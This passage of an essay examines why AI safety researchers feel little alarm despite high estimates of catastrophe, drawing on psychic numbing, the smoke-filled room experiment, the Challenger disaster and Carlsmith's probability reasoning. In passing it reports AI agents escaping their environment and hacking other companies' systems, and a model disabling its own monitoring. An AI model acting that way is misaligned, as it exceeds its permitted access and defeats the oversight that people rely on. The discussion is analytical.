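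The best-supported finding is a mild form of scope insensitivity, in which people value larger benefits more, but far less than in proportion to their size. The preference for small camps appears or reverses depending on how the question is asked. The advantage of an identified victim has mostly failed to hold up. There is surprisingly little direct evidence for psychic numbing itself.

### Square roots

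A common explanation for this mild insensitivity comes from research on the senses. In the nineteenth century, Ernst Weber found that people notice a change in a stimulus only if it grows by a certain percentage. One extra candle is obvious in a dark room and invisible in a bright one. If people judge deaths as they judge light, the weight they give to N deaths follows a curve such as

v(N) = N^b, with b below 1.

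The curve is concave, so each further death adds less weight than the one before. With b = 0.5, the weight is the square root of the number of deaths. One million deaths then have a weight of 1,000, and eight billion have a weight of about 89,400. Killing everyone on Earth would seem about 89 times as bad as killing a million people, although it would kill 8,000 times as many.

The same curve explains why people prefer to help in smaller disasters. Cutting a death toll from 2,000 to 1,000 reduces the weight by 44.7 − 31.6 = 13.1. Cutting it from 99,000 to 98,000 reduces the weight by only 1.6. Both measures save 1,000 people, but the first seems about eight times as valuable.

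Scope insensitivity of this kind could distort a researcher's priorities even if her probabilities are right. A 1 percent chance that everyone dies has an expected loss of 80 million lives, 80 times as many as the certain death of one million people. But if her concern grows with the square root of the number of deaths, the death of everyone seems only about 89 times as bad as the death of one million. A 1 percent chance of it then counts as 0.01 × 89 = 0.89 times as bad, so she would prioritize the smaller disaster.

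Measured values of the exponent b vary widely. For the birds, a hundredfold increase in deaths raised offers by a tenth, so b was about 0.02. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues describe an experiment on wars in which b was 0.32, so nine times as many deaths seemed only about twice as bad. When participants read the same casualties as deaths per day, b rose to 0.99, and concern grew almost in proportion to the deaths. Because b can change this much with wording, it isn't a fixed limit on what people can grasp.

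The right shape for the curve is also debatable. If all lives count equally, b should be 1. Slovic mentions another defensible view, that very large losses are disproportionately bad because they threaten the survival of a whole community. On that view, the curve should get steeper as the death toll approaches the whole population.

### Feeling that falls

In the concave model, every additional victim makes people feel more, if only slightly. Slovic also proposed a collapse model, in which feeling falls as the number of victims rises, so people may feel less for a thousand than for one. If the concave model is right, the prospect of eight billion deaths from AI should upset a researcher at least as much as the prospect of one, but under the collapse model it may upset her less.

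Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne suggested in 2011 that people expect the needs of a large group to be overwhelming, so they dampen their own emotions before these become a burden. In the first of three experiments, participants felt less compassion for a group than for one victim only if they expected to be asked for a donation. In the second, the effect appeared only in people who were good at controlling their emotions. In the third, it appeared when participants were told to control their emotions, but not when they were told to let themselves feel.

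This explanation is attractive for AI safety because someone who takes the risk seriously can expect to spend years of her life working on it. It fits less well with Carlsmith's impression that his calm colleagues were not deliberately protecting their mental health, though people can also damp their emotions unintentionally. The null results on the number of victims and empathetic concern also suggest that there may often be no drop in concern to explain.

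Commitment to a cause may also affect whether concern fades as the number of victims grows. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* reports that concern faded with larger numbers only among people who did not consider themselves environmentalists. If AI safety researchers resemble environmentalists in this respect, results from the general public will overstate how much the researchers' concern fades.

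### Judgments about extinction

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99 percent of people, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars. He thought the opposite, because only the second war ends humanity's future.

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, and one that kills 100 percent. They then asked those who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, whether the difference was greater between the first and second or between the second and third. They counted the latter answer as finding extinction "uniquely bad". Some participants read a version in which the victims were zebras,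 the catastrophe made people sterile, the text reminded them to consider the long term, or humanity would have a wonderful future if it survived. The researchers also recruited 71 people, mostly through effective altruism channels, who named existential risk as their most important cause.

| Share finding extinction uniquely bad | British public | US public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
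|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not tested | not tested |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | not tested | not tested |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | not tested | not tested |
| Wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

All the differences from the basic version were statistically significant among the British and US public, except for sterility in the United States. The students also responded to the promise of a wonderful future. More people found extinction uniquely bad when nobody died or when they were reminded of the long term, so Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and forget the future.

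The 23 percent is not evidence of numbing, because participants who ignore future generations would give the same answer with or without it. If they count every living person equally, the first difference is greater because it is 80 percent of humanity and the second is only 20 percent. If their concern grows with the square root of the number of deaths, the first difference is larger still, at about 89 percent of the total.

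Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked how likely extinction this century would have to be for preventing it to become society's highest priority. The median answer was 30 percent in the United States and 40 percent in China. The same participants' median estimate of the actual chance was 5 percent in the United States and 15 percent in China. Participants in another US sample ranked reducing extinction risk sixth of eight issues on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

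Coleman and colleagues then tried to make the scale of extinction more obvious. They first asked half of 1,000 Americans how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be for preventing it to become the highest priority. This half then gave a median threshold of 9.5 percent for extinction, compared with 20 percent among those who had not considered the city. But they did not prioritize extinction over healthcare, education and other issues any more than the other half did.

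Even 9.5 percent is surprisingly high. Suppose someone requires a 100 percent chance, the highest possible answer, before the city becomes the top priority. If she weighs lives equally, her threshold for the whole world should be 8,000 times lower, or about 0.01 percent. If the weight she gives grows with the square root of the number of lives, it should be about 1.1 percent. A threshold of 9.5 percent implies that weight grows as the number of lives raised to a power of at most about 0.26. This calculation assumes that people set priorities by multiplying probability by weight, and they probably don't. In another experiment, 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value lowered people's median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12 to 5 percent but did not change their priorities.

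### A "separate magisterium"

Yudkowsky made a stronger claim in a 2006 essay, which the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes. He wrote that death tolls such as 500 million, and especially human extinction, seem to trigger a different mode of thinking and enter a "separate magisterium", a domain with its own teaching authority, such as that of a church. He had heard people who would never hurt a child respond to the idea of extinction by suggesting that humanity might not deserve to survive.

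He attributes this to people responding to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Extinction includes the death of one's family and friends and the destruction of Paris and Britain. A proposal to do any of these things would horrify people, but the word "extinction" does not bring them to mind. On this view, the reaction changes when the subject shifts from people dying to the fate of a species and listeners start to philosophize, rather than weakening gradually as victims are added.

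Yudkowsky was reporting his own observations, but there is some support for them in the surveys. In the US samples of Coleman and colleagues, about a quarter of participants said that extinction within the next century would be neither good nor bad, and about 7 percent said that it would be good. Most participants had imagined a catastrophe that killed everyone alive and caused a great deal of suffering. It seems unlikely that a third of Americans would call the destruction of Chicago good or neutral.

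However, nobody seems to have asked the same people both questions, and some participants may have been thinking of the benefits for other species. The results of Schubert and colleagues also count somewhat against the idea of a separate magisterium. In the basic version of their study, most people answered as one would expect if they were counting deaths, and they thought about the fate of humanity mainly when the researchers prompted them to.

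### Experts who face the same number

Two researchers may both believe that if AI kills anyone, it will kill all eight billion people. If one is terrified and the other is calm, the number of victims can't explain the difference. It also can't explain why Bengio came to feel dread within a few months, since the world's population hardly changed in that time.

Researchers' exponents might differ. A researcher with b = 0.4 would treat eight billion deaths as 36 times as bad as one million, and a colleague with b = 0.6 would treat them as 220 times as bad. But choosing an exponent after seeing how afraid someone is does not explain the fear. One would have to measure the exponent on something else, such as her reactions to earthquakes with different death tolls, and then check whether it predicts her fear of AI. No study seems to have done this with AI safety researchers.

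Researchers may also disagree about whom to count. Schubert and colleagues cite an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that humanity's future could contain at least 10^16 lives, more than a million times the number of people alive today. A researcher who includes those lives sees far more at stake than one who doesn't, but this difference in values doesn't mean either is numb. Most people in the field may already accept the larger count. Of the 28 respondents focused on existential risk who answered the basic version, 24 found extinction uniquely bad. If such a person doesn't feel the risk, her feelings probably fall short of her own judgment of how bad extinction would be. The sample was small, however, and the study did not measure fear.

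Numbing better explains what most experts have in common. Nobody's dread of extinction is eight billion times their dread of one death, and nobody could function if it were. If feeling rises slowly with the number of deaths, or stops rising, a researcher shouldn't expect extinction to feel much worse than a large earthquake, even if she thinks it is far worse.

Someone who feels almost nothing is harder to explain. A researcher might be as alarmed as Rabi by a ten percent chance of dying of pneumonia, but calm about a ten percent chance that AI kills everyone, herself included. The concave model can't account for this. The collapse model might, but the experiments behind it measured compassion for strangers, not fear for oneself. Delay and the lack of a clear picture are at least as plausible as explanations.

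She could check whether the number of victims affects how she feels by imagining AI killing only her, or only her daughter. If she feels more, then thinking about everyone at once was probably part of what kept her calm. If she still feels nothing, the number of victims is probably not the reason she is calm.

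## How colleagues and professional habits lower alarm

A researcher may also stay calm because everyone around her is calm. The best-known evidence for this comes from *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. Students at Columbia University filled in a questionnaire in a waiting room while smoke began to come through a wall vent. The psychologists watched for six minutes to see who would report it.

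In Latané and Darley's experiment, 18 of the 24 students who waited alone reported the smoke (75 percent). Ten others each waited with two actors told to ignore it, and only one of the ten reported it. The other nine stayed for the full six minutes, coughing, rubbing their eyes and opening the window. *The Smoke-Filled Room* (Alex, 2008) quotes the psychologists' description of them "doggedly working on their questionnaires". When three real students waited together, somebody reported the smoke in only three of eight groups (38 percent).

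If students in groups had been as likely to report the smoke as students who were alone, somebody would have reported it in 98 percent of the groups (1 − 0.25³). A rate of 38 percent corresponds to each student having only about a 15 percent chance of reporting it.

The usual explanation is that the students reassure each other by hiding their own uncertainty. A student notices the smoke and isn't sure what it means. He doesn't want to look panicky, so he keeps his face still and glances at the other two. They are doing the same, so they look calm, and he assumes they have judged the smoke harmless and relaxes a little. They see that he is calm and relax too. Gizmodo's *Watch people try to act cool in a room filling with smoke* describes looking at others in this way as gathering information, which is sensible if their calm is evidence about the danger.

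A student who sees two other people stay calm can wrongly treat their calm as two independent opinions. Suppose he thinks a fire is as likely as not. He assumes that someone who believed there was a fire would look calm 25 percent of the time, and someone who didn't would look calm 90 percent of the time. On those assumptions, seeing two calm faces should lower his estimate from 50 percent to about 7 percent. But if everyone is hiding their worry, people look calm equally often whether or not they believe there is a fire, and his estimate should stay at 50 percent.

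*Bystander Apathy*, an essay by Yudkowsky, lists a second process, diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone hopes that somebody else will act first and face the consequences. That could keep a frightened person from acting without making him less frightened. But in Latané and Darley's interviews, students who hadn't reported the smoke said they had decided it wasn't from a fire. Some thought it was steam or vapor from the air conditioning, and two suggested it was a "truth gas" to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. The group seems to have affected what they believed as well as what they did. A calm researcher who still puts the risk at 20 percent is different, because she has kept her belief.

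The experiment was small, and people in groups often do help. *Bystander Effect* describes a study of public conflicts in three cities in which somebody usually intervened. It points out that a victim may be more likely to get help from a crowd even if each person in it is more hesitant. A street fight is also easier to recognize as an emergency than smoke from a vent, and AI risk is much more like the smoke in that respect.

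### No fire alarm for AI

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, applied the smoke-filled room experiment to AI that can do most of what people can. He observed that people walk out when they hear a fire alarm but sit still when they see smoke under a door, even though smoke is better evidence of a fire because most alarms are false. He thinks people respond to an alarm because it creates common knowledge. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody loses face by leaving.

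He predicted that AI would never have such an alarm, because people could always dispute what an advance meant. After a computer mastered the board game Go, for example, anyone could say that Go had been easier than expected. He also described a conference panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom agreed that human-level AI was very far off. He asked them for the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. He concluded that the panelists' confidence came from what was acceptable to say, and that they had no real forecast.

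One reader objected that people obey fire alarms because they have practiced fire drills at school since childhood. If that is right, practice may matter more than common knowledge, and AI researchers could agree on a warning sign in advance and rehearse their response.

Yudkowsky was writing about people who said AI was far away, so his argument explains low estimates better than the gap. People in an office where everyone openly says "15 percent" know what their colleagues believe, but may misjudge how they feel. A newcomer who hears ten people say "15 percent" and then sees them go to lunch as usual may conclude that 15 percent is nothing to get upset about, and become less alarmed without changing her estimate. This version of the loop is plausible, but nobody appears to have tested it.

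The public warnings of September 2026 made alarm much less embarrassing to express. Within a week, Coxon's resignation post had 170 million views and Hubinger's reply had 42 million, according to *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026). An employee who says at lunch that AI could kill everyone is now repeating what senior colleagues have said in public. There was also more evidence of danger. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents had escaped their intended environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, after which OpenAI paused some of its model development, as Axios reported.

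But people still disagree about what the warnings mean. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed on the public. The security experts in Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* want tighter oversight but not panic. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the country can't pause because China won't. Unlike a fire alarm, which tells people to leave the building, Coxon's warning gave those who believed it no obvious action to take.

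Yudkowsky expected the disagreement to last almost until the end, so he could count all this as confirmation. But his prediction is hard to refute, because any warning leaves somebody unconvinced. He seems to have been right that no event would produce agreement about what to do, but too pessimistic about whether people could voice alarm without looking foolish.

### The language of nuclear strategists

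A profession's vocabulary can make a danger easier to discuss calmly. In 1984 the social scientist Carol Cohn attended a summer workshop on nuclear weapons taught by strategists, then spent a year among them as a participant observer. She learned to talk as they did and described the results in *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (1987). The strategists called dead civilians "collateral damage" and attacks on cities "countervalue." She liked many of them, and they were not obviously callous.

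Carol Cohn was surprised by how learning nuclear strategists' jargon affected her. The jargon was fun to use, and mastering it gave her a feeling of control. It also let her think about nuclear war from the position of the weapons' users rather than their victims. As she became more fluent, she found it harder to express her own concerns. The strategists' vocabulary didn't include "peace", and the nearest equivalent was "strategic stability". When she used plain English, they treated her as naive.

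Cohn did not measure anyone's fear, and calm people may be more likely to become nuclear strategists. Her account of her own change describes only one person, but it is therefore more informative than her account of the strategists, because she could compare her thinking before and after she learned the language.

AI researchers also talk about catastrophe in what Axios calls a "probabilistic dialect". According to the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they trade p(doom) numbers around water coolers, often in double digits. The supplement contrasts them with bridge engineers, who generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. Anthropic used even more formal language in the prospectus for its November 2026 share sale, which warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's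 culture clash*).

The comparison with Cohn's strategists holds only in part, because "collateral damage" obscures the deaths it refers to, while "doom" is blunt. If p(doom) dulls alarm, it probably does so by changing the conversation. When a colleague says "15 percent", the natural reply is to ask why not 10 or 30, and the two can comfortably discuss that without having to ask whether they should be building the system at all. Yet a number can also sharpen alarm, as Rabi's reply to Fermi showed.

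### Climate scientists at work and in the air

Climate scientists are a closer comparison for safety researchers than nuclear strategists are, because most climate scientists study a danger in the hope of reducing it. For *Keeping the heart a long way from the brain* (2017), Lesley Head and Theresa Harada interviewed a small group of Australian climate scientists to study emotional labor, the work of managing one's feelings to do a job. The scientists described anxiety and loss, but also pleasure in their research. To keep working, they stressed that science should be dispassionate, suppressed painful feelings, joked, and switched off when they went home.

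These scientists had a particular reason to seem dispassionate, because opponents of climate science were attacking their credibility. AI researchers who feared looking foolish in 2017 were in a similar position, though this is less true now. Interviews with a few volunteers can't show how common such habits are, or whether the scientists would have worked less well without them. But they show that a composed expert may still be afraid and trying to control it. Safety researchers may be worse at switching off, which was the most common difficulty in Greenberg's survey.

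Professional habits also affect what climate researchers do. For *Use of Aviation by Climate Change Researchers* (2020), Lorraine Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed more than 1,400 university researchers about their travel. Climate researchers reported about five flights a year, and researchers in other fields about four. Among professors, the figures were about nine and eight. But climate researchers were more likely to have taken steps to reduce their flying or offset its emissions.

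The survey suggests that knowing about a danger does not free people from the ordinary demands of their job. It does not show that climate researchers fail to feel the danger they study. Academic careers reward conferences and fieldwork, and one person's flights make almost no difference to the climate, so a researcher could be frightened and still take her nine flights and pay for the offsets. Something similar may be true of a safety researcher who is alarmed by the pace of AI development but has to test each new model on the schedule her company sets.

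### Burned O-rings

Engineers can also grow used to a danger by repeatedly deciding, for good technical reasons, that it is acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. She drew on documents and testimony from the official investigations and on her own interviews.

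The cause was a failed joint in one of the shuttle's booster rockets. Rubber seals called O-rings were supposed to keep hot gas inside, and the design did not allow for any damage to them. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. They analyzed the damage, concluded that the seal still had a margin of safety, and kept flying. When later flights came back with eroded seals, the engineers compared them with the damage they had already accepted, so erosion that would have been shocking in 1980 became normal. Vaughan argues that the people involved were mostly following the rules, and rejects the popular story that managers knowingly gambled with the crew's lives.

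This differs from habituation, because the engineers' standard of acceptable damage shifted while some of them still felt alarm. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against flying in such cold weather. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, later testified that he could not quantify his concern and could say only that the cold was "away from goodness". NASA's engineering culture expected numbers, and his company's managers overruled him. His workplace did little to reduce his fear, but he had no accepted way to use it as an argument.

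Yudkowsky and Soares, with Duncan Sabien (2026), describe events that could fit Vaughan's pattern in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. In their account, AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, soon reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. Showing that this was normalization would require a record of staff examining the early escapes, judging them tolerable, and then measuring later ones against them. The worsening incidents alone don't show this, since they could also have come from more capable models or from people being too busy to look. OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face attack is some evidence that its staff still regarded that incident as abnormal.

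### The mood inside the labs

*Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026), the most detailed personal account from inside a lab, covers October 2022 to May 2023, when Anthropic had about forty people in its San Francisco office. Vendrov recalls a lunch at which someone said that everyone was there because they were worried about existential risk. Vendrov's teammate answered that some of them just thought the technology was cool. After an awkward pause, the subject changed.

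That is nearly the reverse of the smoke-filled room experiment, because the unworried person was the one who made things awkward. At a company like this, worry may be the expected attitude, and people can express it over lunch without feeling much. The awkwardness may also have kept unworried staff quiet, which would make the company seem more alarmed than it was.

Vendrov's own unease was mainly about whether the company was doing what mattered. He had a gut feeling that it wasn't, but he couldn't win any of the arguments, so he "swallowed" his doubts and resolved to find better evidence. Like Boisjoly, he couldn't put his worry in a form his colleagues found persuasive. He warns that he is reconstructing events from memory, that he was junior, and that emotionally intense moments are the easiest to remember.

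The Washington Post later spoke to more than a dozen people familiar with Anthropic's culture, including current and former employees. Its report, excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), quotes a 2022 memo in which Amodei told staff that AI had a 20 to 30 percent chance of leading to "the destruction or permanent stunting of humanity". A former employee described a pervasive feeling that staff would "put on our capes" and be the responsible ones. This feeling could lower alarm without lowering anyone's risk estimate, since a danger is less frightening when the people handling it seem to be the best available.

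Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025, wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* that many people there worked on safety. But he saw more focus on practical risks, such as abuse and self-harm, than on theoretical ones, such as AI rapidly improving itself. A colleague's calm about abuse and self-harm is weak evidence of how she would feel about extinction, which she may rarely have had to discuss.

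By late 2026, the mood at Anthropic and OpenAI was no longer calm. Drawing on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be safely released. Some people wanted the companies to stop training new ones, and several employees said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it may slow down or hold back even when doing so is costly.

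People who talk to reporters are probably more alarmed than those who don't, so Mills's sources can't show what the typical employee feels. Anthropic has also grown to more than 5,000 people, and Nolan reports, citing three former employees and two others familiar with the company, that it has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judges that culture relatively strong but still inadequate. Moods may now differ considerably between teams. Still, two dozen worried sources make it hard to believe that working in a lab reliably makes people calm. If calm can spread among colleagues, alarm presumably can too, particularly after an incident everyone has heard about.

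### Competence or numbness

Staying calm can also be part of doing a dangerous job well, as with the surgeon described earlier. The Australian climate scientists controlled their feelings so they could keep studying the climate. In AI safety, a frightened evaluator may misread a test result or burn out within a year.

This reply is partly right, but a surgeon whose calm made her careless would soon see more of her patients do badly. AI researchers have never had feedback about a catastrophe, so their composure could turn into carelessness without anybody noticing. The best way to tell composure from carelessness is to see whether calm people still respond more strongly to worse news. A competent evaluator might report a trivial bug and a model that has disabled its own monitoring in the same level voice, but she would stop the test for the second, while a numb evaluator would file both reports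 and continue.

A lab could test this with its own version of the smoke-filled room experiment. It would give evaluators two records of a model's behavior, one harmless and one containing ambiguous signs of sabotage. Some evaluators would read them alone, and others beside two senior colleagues whom the lab had told to look unconcerned. If evaluators reported the suspicious record much more often than the harmless one, and equally often in both settings, their calm would appear to reflect competence. If they reported it when alone but not with the colleagues, the group would be suppressing their response. If they failed to report it even when alone, they might be numb, or the signs might be too hard to spot, so the lab would need to check that they could identify the signs when asked directly.

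Existing records could also help. Many teams write down in advance which test results would make them delay a release. When a result exceeds one of these limits, the team can delay the release or change the limit. Changing it is sometimes right, because the original limit may have been a poor guess. But the engineers Vaughan studied also had reasons each time they accepted more damage, so an outside reviewer could ask whether the team would have accepted its reason for the change before seeing the result.

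## How gut feeling enters the stated probability

A researcher's calm may also lower the probability she gives. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes Hinton as telling CNN that people who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe are "just giving you their gut feeling". If he is even partly right, her estimate depends partly on how afraid she feels. The gap between her estimate and her fear may then look smaller than it is, because her calm has already lowered the estimate.

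Even a careful estimate can depend on mood. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) assigned probabilities to six premises and arrived at about a 5 percent chance of catastrophe by 2070. He added in a footnote that his central estimate ranged from about 1 to 10 percent, depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind. These two influences are hard to separate because a gloomy person tends to think of reasons for pessimism.

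### From 42 percent to 18

In the essay that describes his own lack of fear, Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, also shows how a calm gut can distort an estimate. His example is GPT-6, then a distant prospect. Suppose someone is 80 percent confident that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If it is, she puts the chance of doom at 50 percent, and if it isn't, at 10 percent. Her overall estimate is

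0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

Now suppose she lets her gut answer while the model is still years away. She knows in the abstract that a frighteningly capable model would be bad news, but it doesn't frighten her yet, so she says 20 percent for that case instead of 50. Her overall estimate becomes

0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 18%.

The missing 24 points come entirely from how weakly she imagines one case, since she hasn't changed her mind about how likely the model is. If she doesn't separate the cases, she may say 10 percent, which would be right only if she were sure that no such model was coming.

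Her estimate of 18 percent is coherent if she would still say 20 percent when she met the model. But if she would then say 50, someone could exploit her. In Carlsmith's version, which ignores the problem of collecting the money, she agrees today that if GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart, she will sell a ticket for $30 that pays $100 in the event of doom. At 20 percent the ticket is worth $20, so $30 looks like a good price. When the model arrives, her gut reaction makes the ticket worth $50 to her, but she still has to sell it for $30. A buyer who had predicted this could sell it back to her for $45, leaving her $15 poorer whether or not the catastrophe happened.

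People have to decide how to spend the years before the model arrives, even if they can refuse suspicious bets, as one reader of the essay replied. A researcher who spends those years on something other than alignment because the risk seems to be 18 percent, and later wishes she hadn't, has made much the same mistake.

### How much alarm a person can expect

When her estimate is 42 percent, she is 80 percent sure she will later be at 50 percent and 20 percent sure she will be at 10 percent. The average of these, weighted by their probabilities, is 42 percent. Any coherent person's present credence equals the average of the credences they might have later, weighted by how likely they think each one is. If that average were higher than her present credence, she would be expecting evidence she hadn't yet taken into account, and she should raise her credence now.

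This limits how much more worried she can expect to become. Let p be her present credence, and let q be the chance that it will rise to at least x times p. If it does rise that far, it will be at least xp. If it doesn't, it will be at least zero, because no probability is negative. The average therefore satisfies

p ≥ q × xp + (1 − q) × 0, which gives q ≤ 1/x.

She should think there is at most a 50 percent chance that her credence will double, and at most a 10 percent chance that it will rise tenfold. These limits also cover rises that later reverse, because she can imagine stopping following the news the first time her credence reaches xp, and the same calculation applies to her credence at that point.

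The limit requires people with very low estimates to be very confident that they will never adopt high ones. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, skeptics put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12 percent and concerned experts put it at 20 percent. A coherent person at 0.12 percent should think there is at most a 0.6 percent chance (0.12 / 20) that her estimate will ever rise to 20 percent.

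No matching limit applies to falling estimates. Someone at 10 percent can coherently think it 60 percent likely that she will drop to 5 percent, if she otherwise expects to rise to 17.5 percent. But people who are almost certain of doom have a tiny credence in survival, and the limit applies to rises in that credence. Axios reports that the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of doom at 99.99 percent, which leaves 0.01 percent for survival. He should therefore think there is at most a 1 percent chance that he will ever come down to 99 percent.

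This rule is easy to apply too strictly. Carlsmith imagines someone pestered into giving a probability that the next president will be a potato. She says one in 10^50, changes it to one in 10^40, and is told that a good reasoner would have thought such a change almost impossible. But she made up both numbers on the spot and never had the settled beliefs that the rule assumes. People also shouldn't hold down a new estimate to make an old one look coherent. If the old one was wrong, Carlsmith thinks it is best to say "oops" and change it.

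### The river

People can still reasonably predict which way their estimates will move. Carlsmith illustrates this with an example from Katja Grace of AI Impacts. A woman in a boat is 80 percent sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign a mile ahead will tell her so. If there is one, she thinks it has a 10 percent chance of being big enough to kill her. Her chance of dying is therefore 80 percent of 10 percent, or 8 percent.

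She is also 80 percent sure that in a mile she will see no sign and her estimate will rise to 10 percent. She can predict that she will become more worried, even though she will probably survive. She shouldn't raise her estimate to 10 percent now, because there is a 20 percent chance that she will see the sign and lower it to zero. Going from 8 to 10 percent is a rise by a factor of 1.25, and the chance of a rise that large can be at most 1/1.25, or 80 percent.

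Some moderate views of AI are like this. A person may think that human-level AI will probably arrive by 2070 and that, if it does, there is a small chance it will kill everyone. Every year in which progress doesn't stall should make her slightly more worried, until she learns whether the AI is the deadly kind. She may get clues about that earlier than in the example, where she can't hear from upstream how big the waterfall is. Tests of whether models deceive their developers, for instance, may provide some. If she jumps to 50 percent on passing the place where the sign would have been, she must have learned something surprising, or she never really believed the 10 percent.

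### Carlsmith's five percent

Carlsmith decided that his own report had underestimated the risk. He had given each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

| By 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, highly capable AI that makes plans and understands power | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Building it so that it doesn't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building a dangerous but attractive version | 40% |
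| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5 percent. Since the catastrophe requires the AI in the first row, its probability once such AI is possible is 5/65, or just under 8 percent. Carlsmith's estimate implied that if he saw machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, possibly billions of them, he would be about 92 percent confident that humanity would be fine. But he actually expected to feel much more than 8 percent scared. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. If he left the 65 percent unchanged, his confidence in safety given advanced AI fell below 85 percent.

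A reader had raised a similar objection in a comment on the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, pointing out that 5 percent meant being about 95 percent confident that there would be no such disaster, which seemed like a lot of confidence. In an appendix, Carlsmith restated his premises as reasons why things would go well and still got about 95 percent, though he admitted that he had become used to his original numbers.

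Carlsmith's gut may not be the only reason his estimate was low. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that the report's framing pushes estimates down, because it focuses on how catastrophe might happen instead of how humanity might reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Carlsmith had warned that people hesitate to give any single premise a very high probability, so adding premises tends to lower the total. He also warned that someone judging a later premise may not fully imagine that the earlier ones have come true, which is very close to the mistake in his GPT-6 example.

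By the 1/x rule, Carlsmith should have thought in 2021 that his estimate had less than a 50 percent chance of ever more than doubling. It more than doubled within about a year. One such rise is weak evidence of a mistake, since a coherent person could experience it almost half the time, and he allows that he may have received enough worrying evidence to justify it. But he thinks he was simply wrong, because he could have foreseen his reaction without any new evidence.

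### Unease about the argument

Raising an estimate to correct for a gut feeling of calm is a mistake if the feeling is right. Carlsmith used to think that when his gut wasn't convinced, his head should perhaps be more skeptical. The forecaster Nuño Sempere gives such feelings weight in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, where he describes his unease about estimates such as 80 percent by 2070. He warns that some of the reasons he offers may be rationalizations, so he might want to change his estimate because of the unease.

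Sempere distrusts long chains of reasoning built from imperfect concepts. His example is the argument for funding government entirely by a tax on land value, which holds that the tax can't discourage anyone from producing land because the supply is fixed. But somebody has to measure the land's value separately from the value of whatever stands on it, and that step may introduce inefficiency. Many early arguments about AI likewise assumed systems quite unlike today's, and Sempere doesn't know which of them still apply.

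Sempere also thinks the arguments people hear are a biased sample. A small, intelligent community has spent years developing the case that AI is dangerous, while people who find it absurd usually leave and work on something else. A newcomer may lose every debate and still be right, just as someone who can't refute a skilled theologian on the spot may still be right. Sempere adds that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area often come to see more risk, which he attributes partly to social pressure. People who are cut off from their usual surroundings accept many beliefs more easily, including false ones.

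These are good reasons to doubt an 80 percent estimate, but they don't justify calm. Sempere's own estimate of doom is around 10 percent, and he puts the chance that advanced, power-seeking AI will be feasible by 2070 at about 40 percent. If both figures cover the same period and all the danger comes from such AI, they imply a 25 percent risk of doom if it becomes feasible, about three times what Carlsmith's original report implied. Carlsmith had already tried to allow for some of the same doubts. He wrote that his picture felt like "a very specific way things could go", and that most of the people he discussed it with already worried about AI. A reader who lowers his 5 percent estimate because of her own unease about the argument may be counting the same doubts twice.

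The argument against trusting gut feeling is that people often feel calm about things that are certain to happen. Carlsmith describes young men who set off for war among flags and smiling relatives. Some would have said, if asked, that the trenches would be horrible and that friends would die, but they felt this only when they got there. Likewise, people who usually feel calm about death can stop feeling calm when a doctor says they have months to live. In both cases, the earlier calm did not mean that people were wrong about what would happen.

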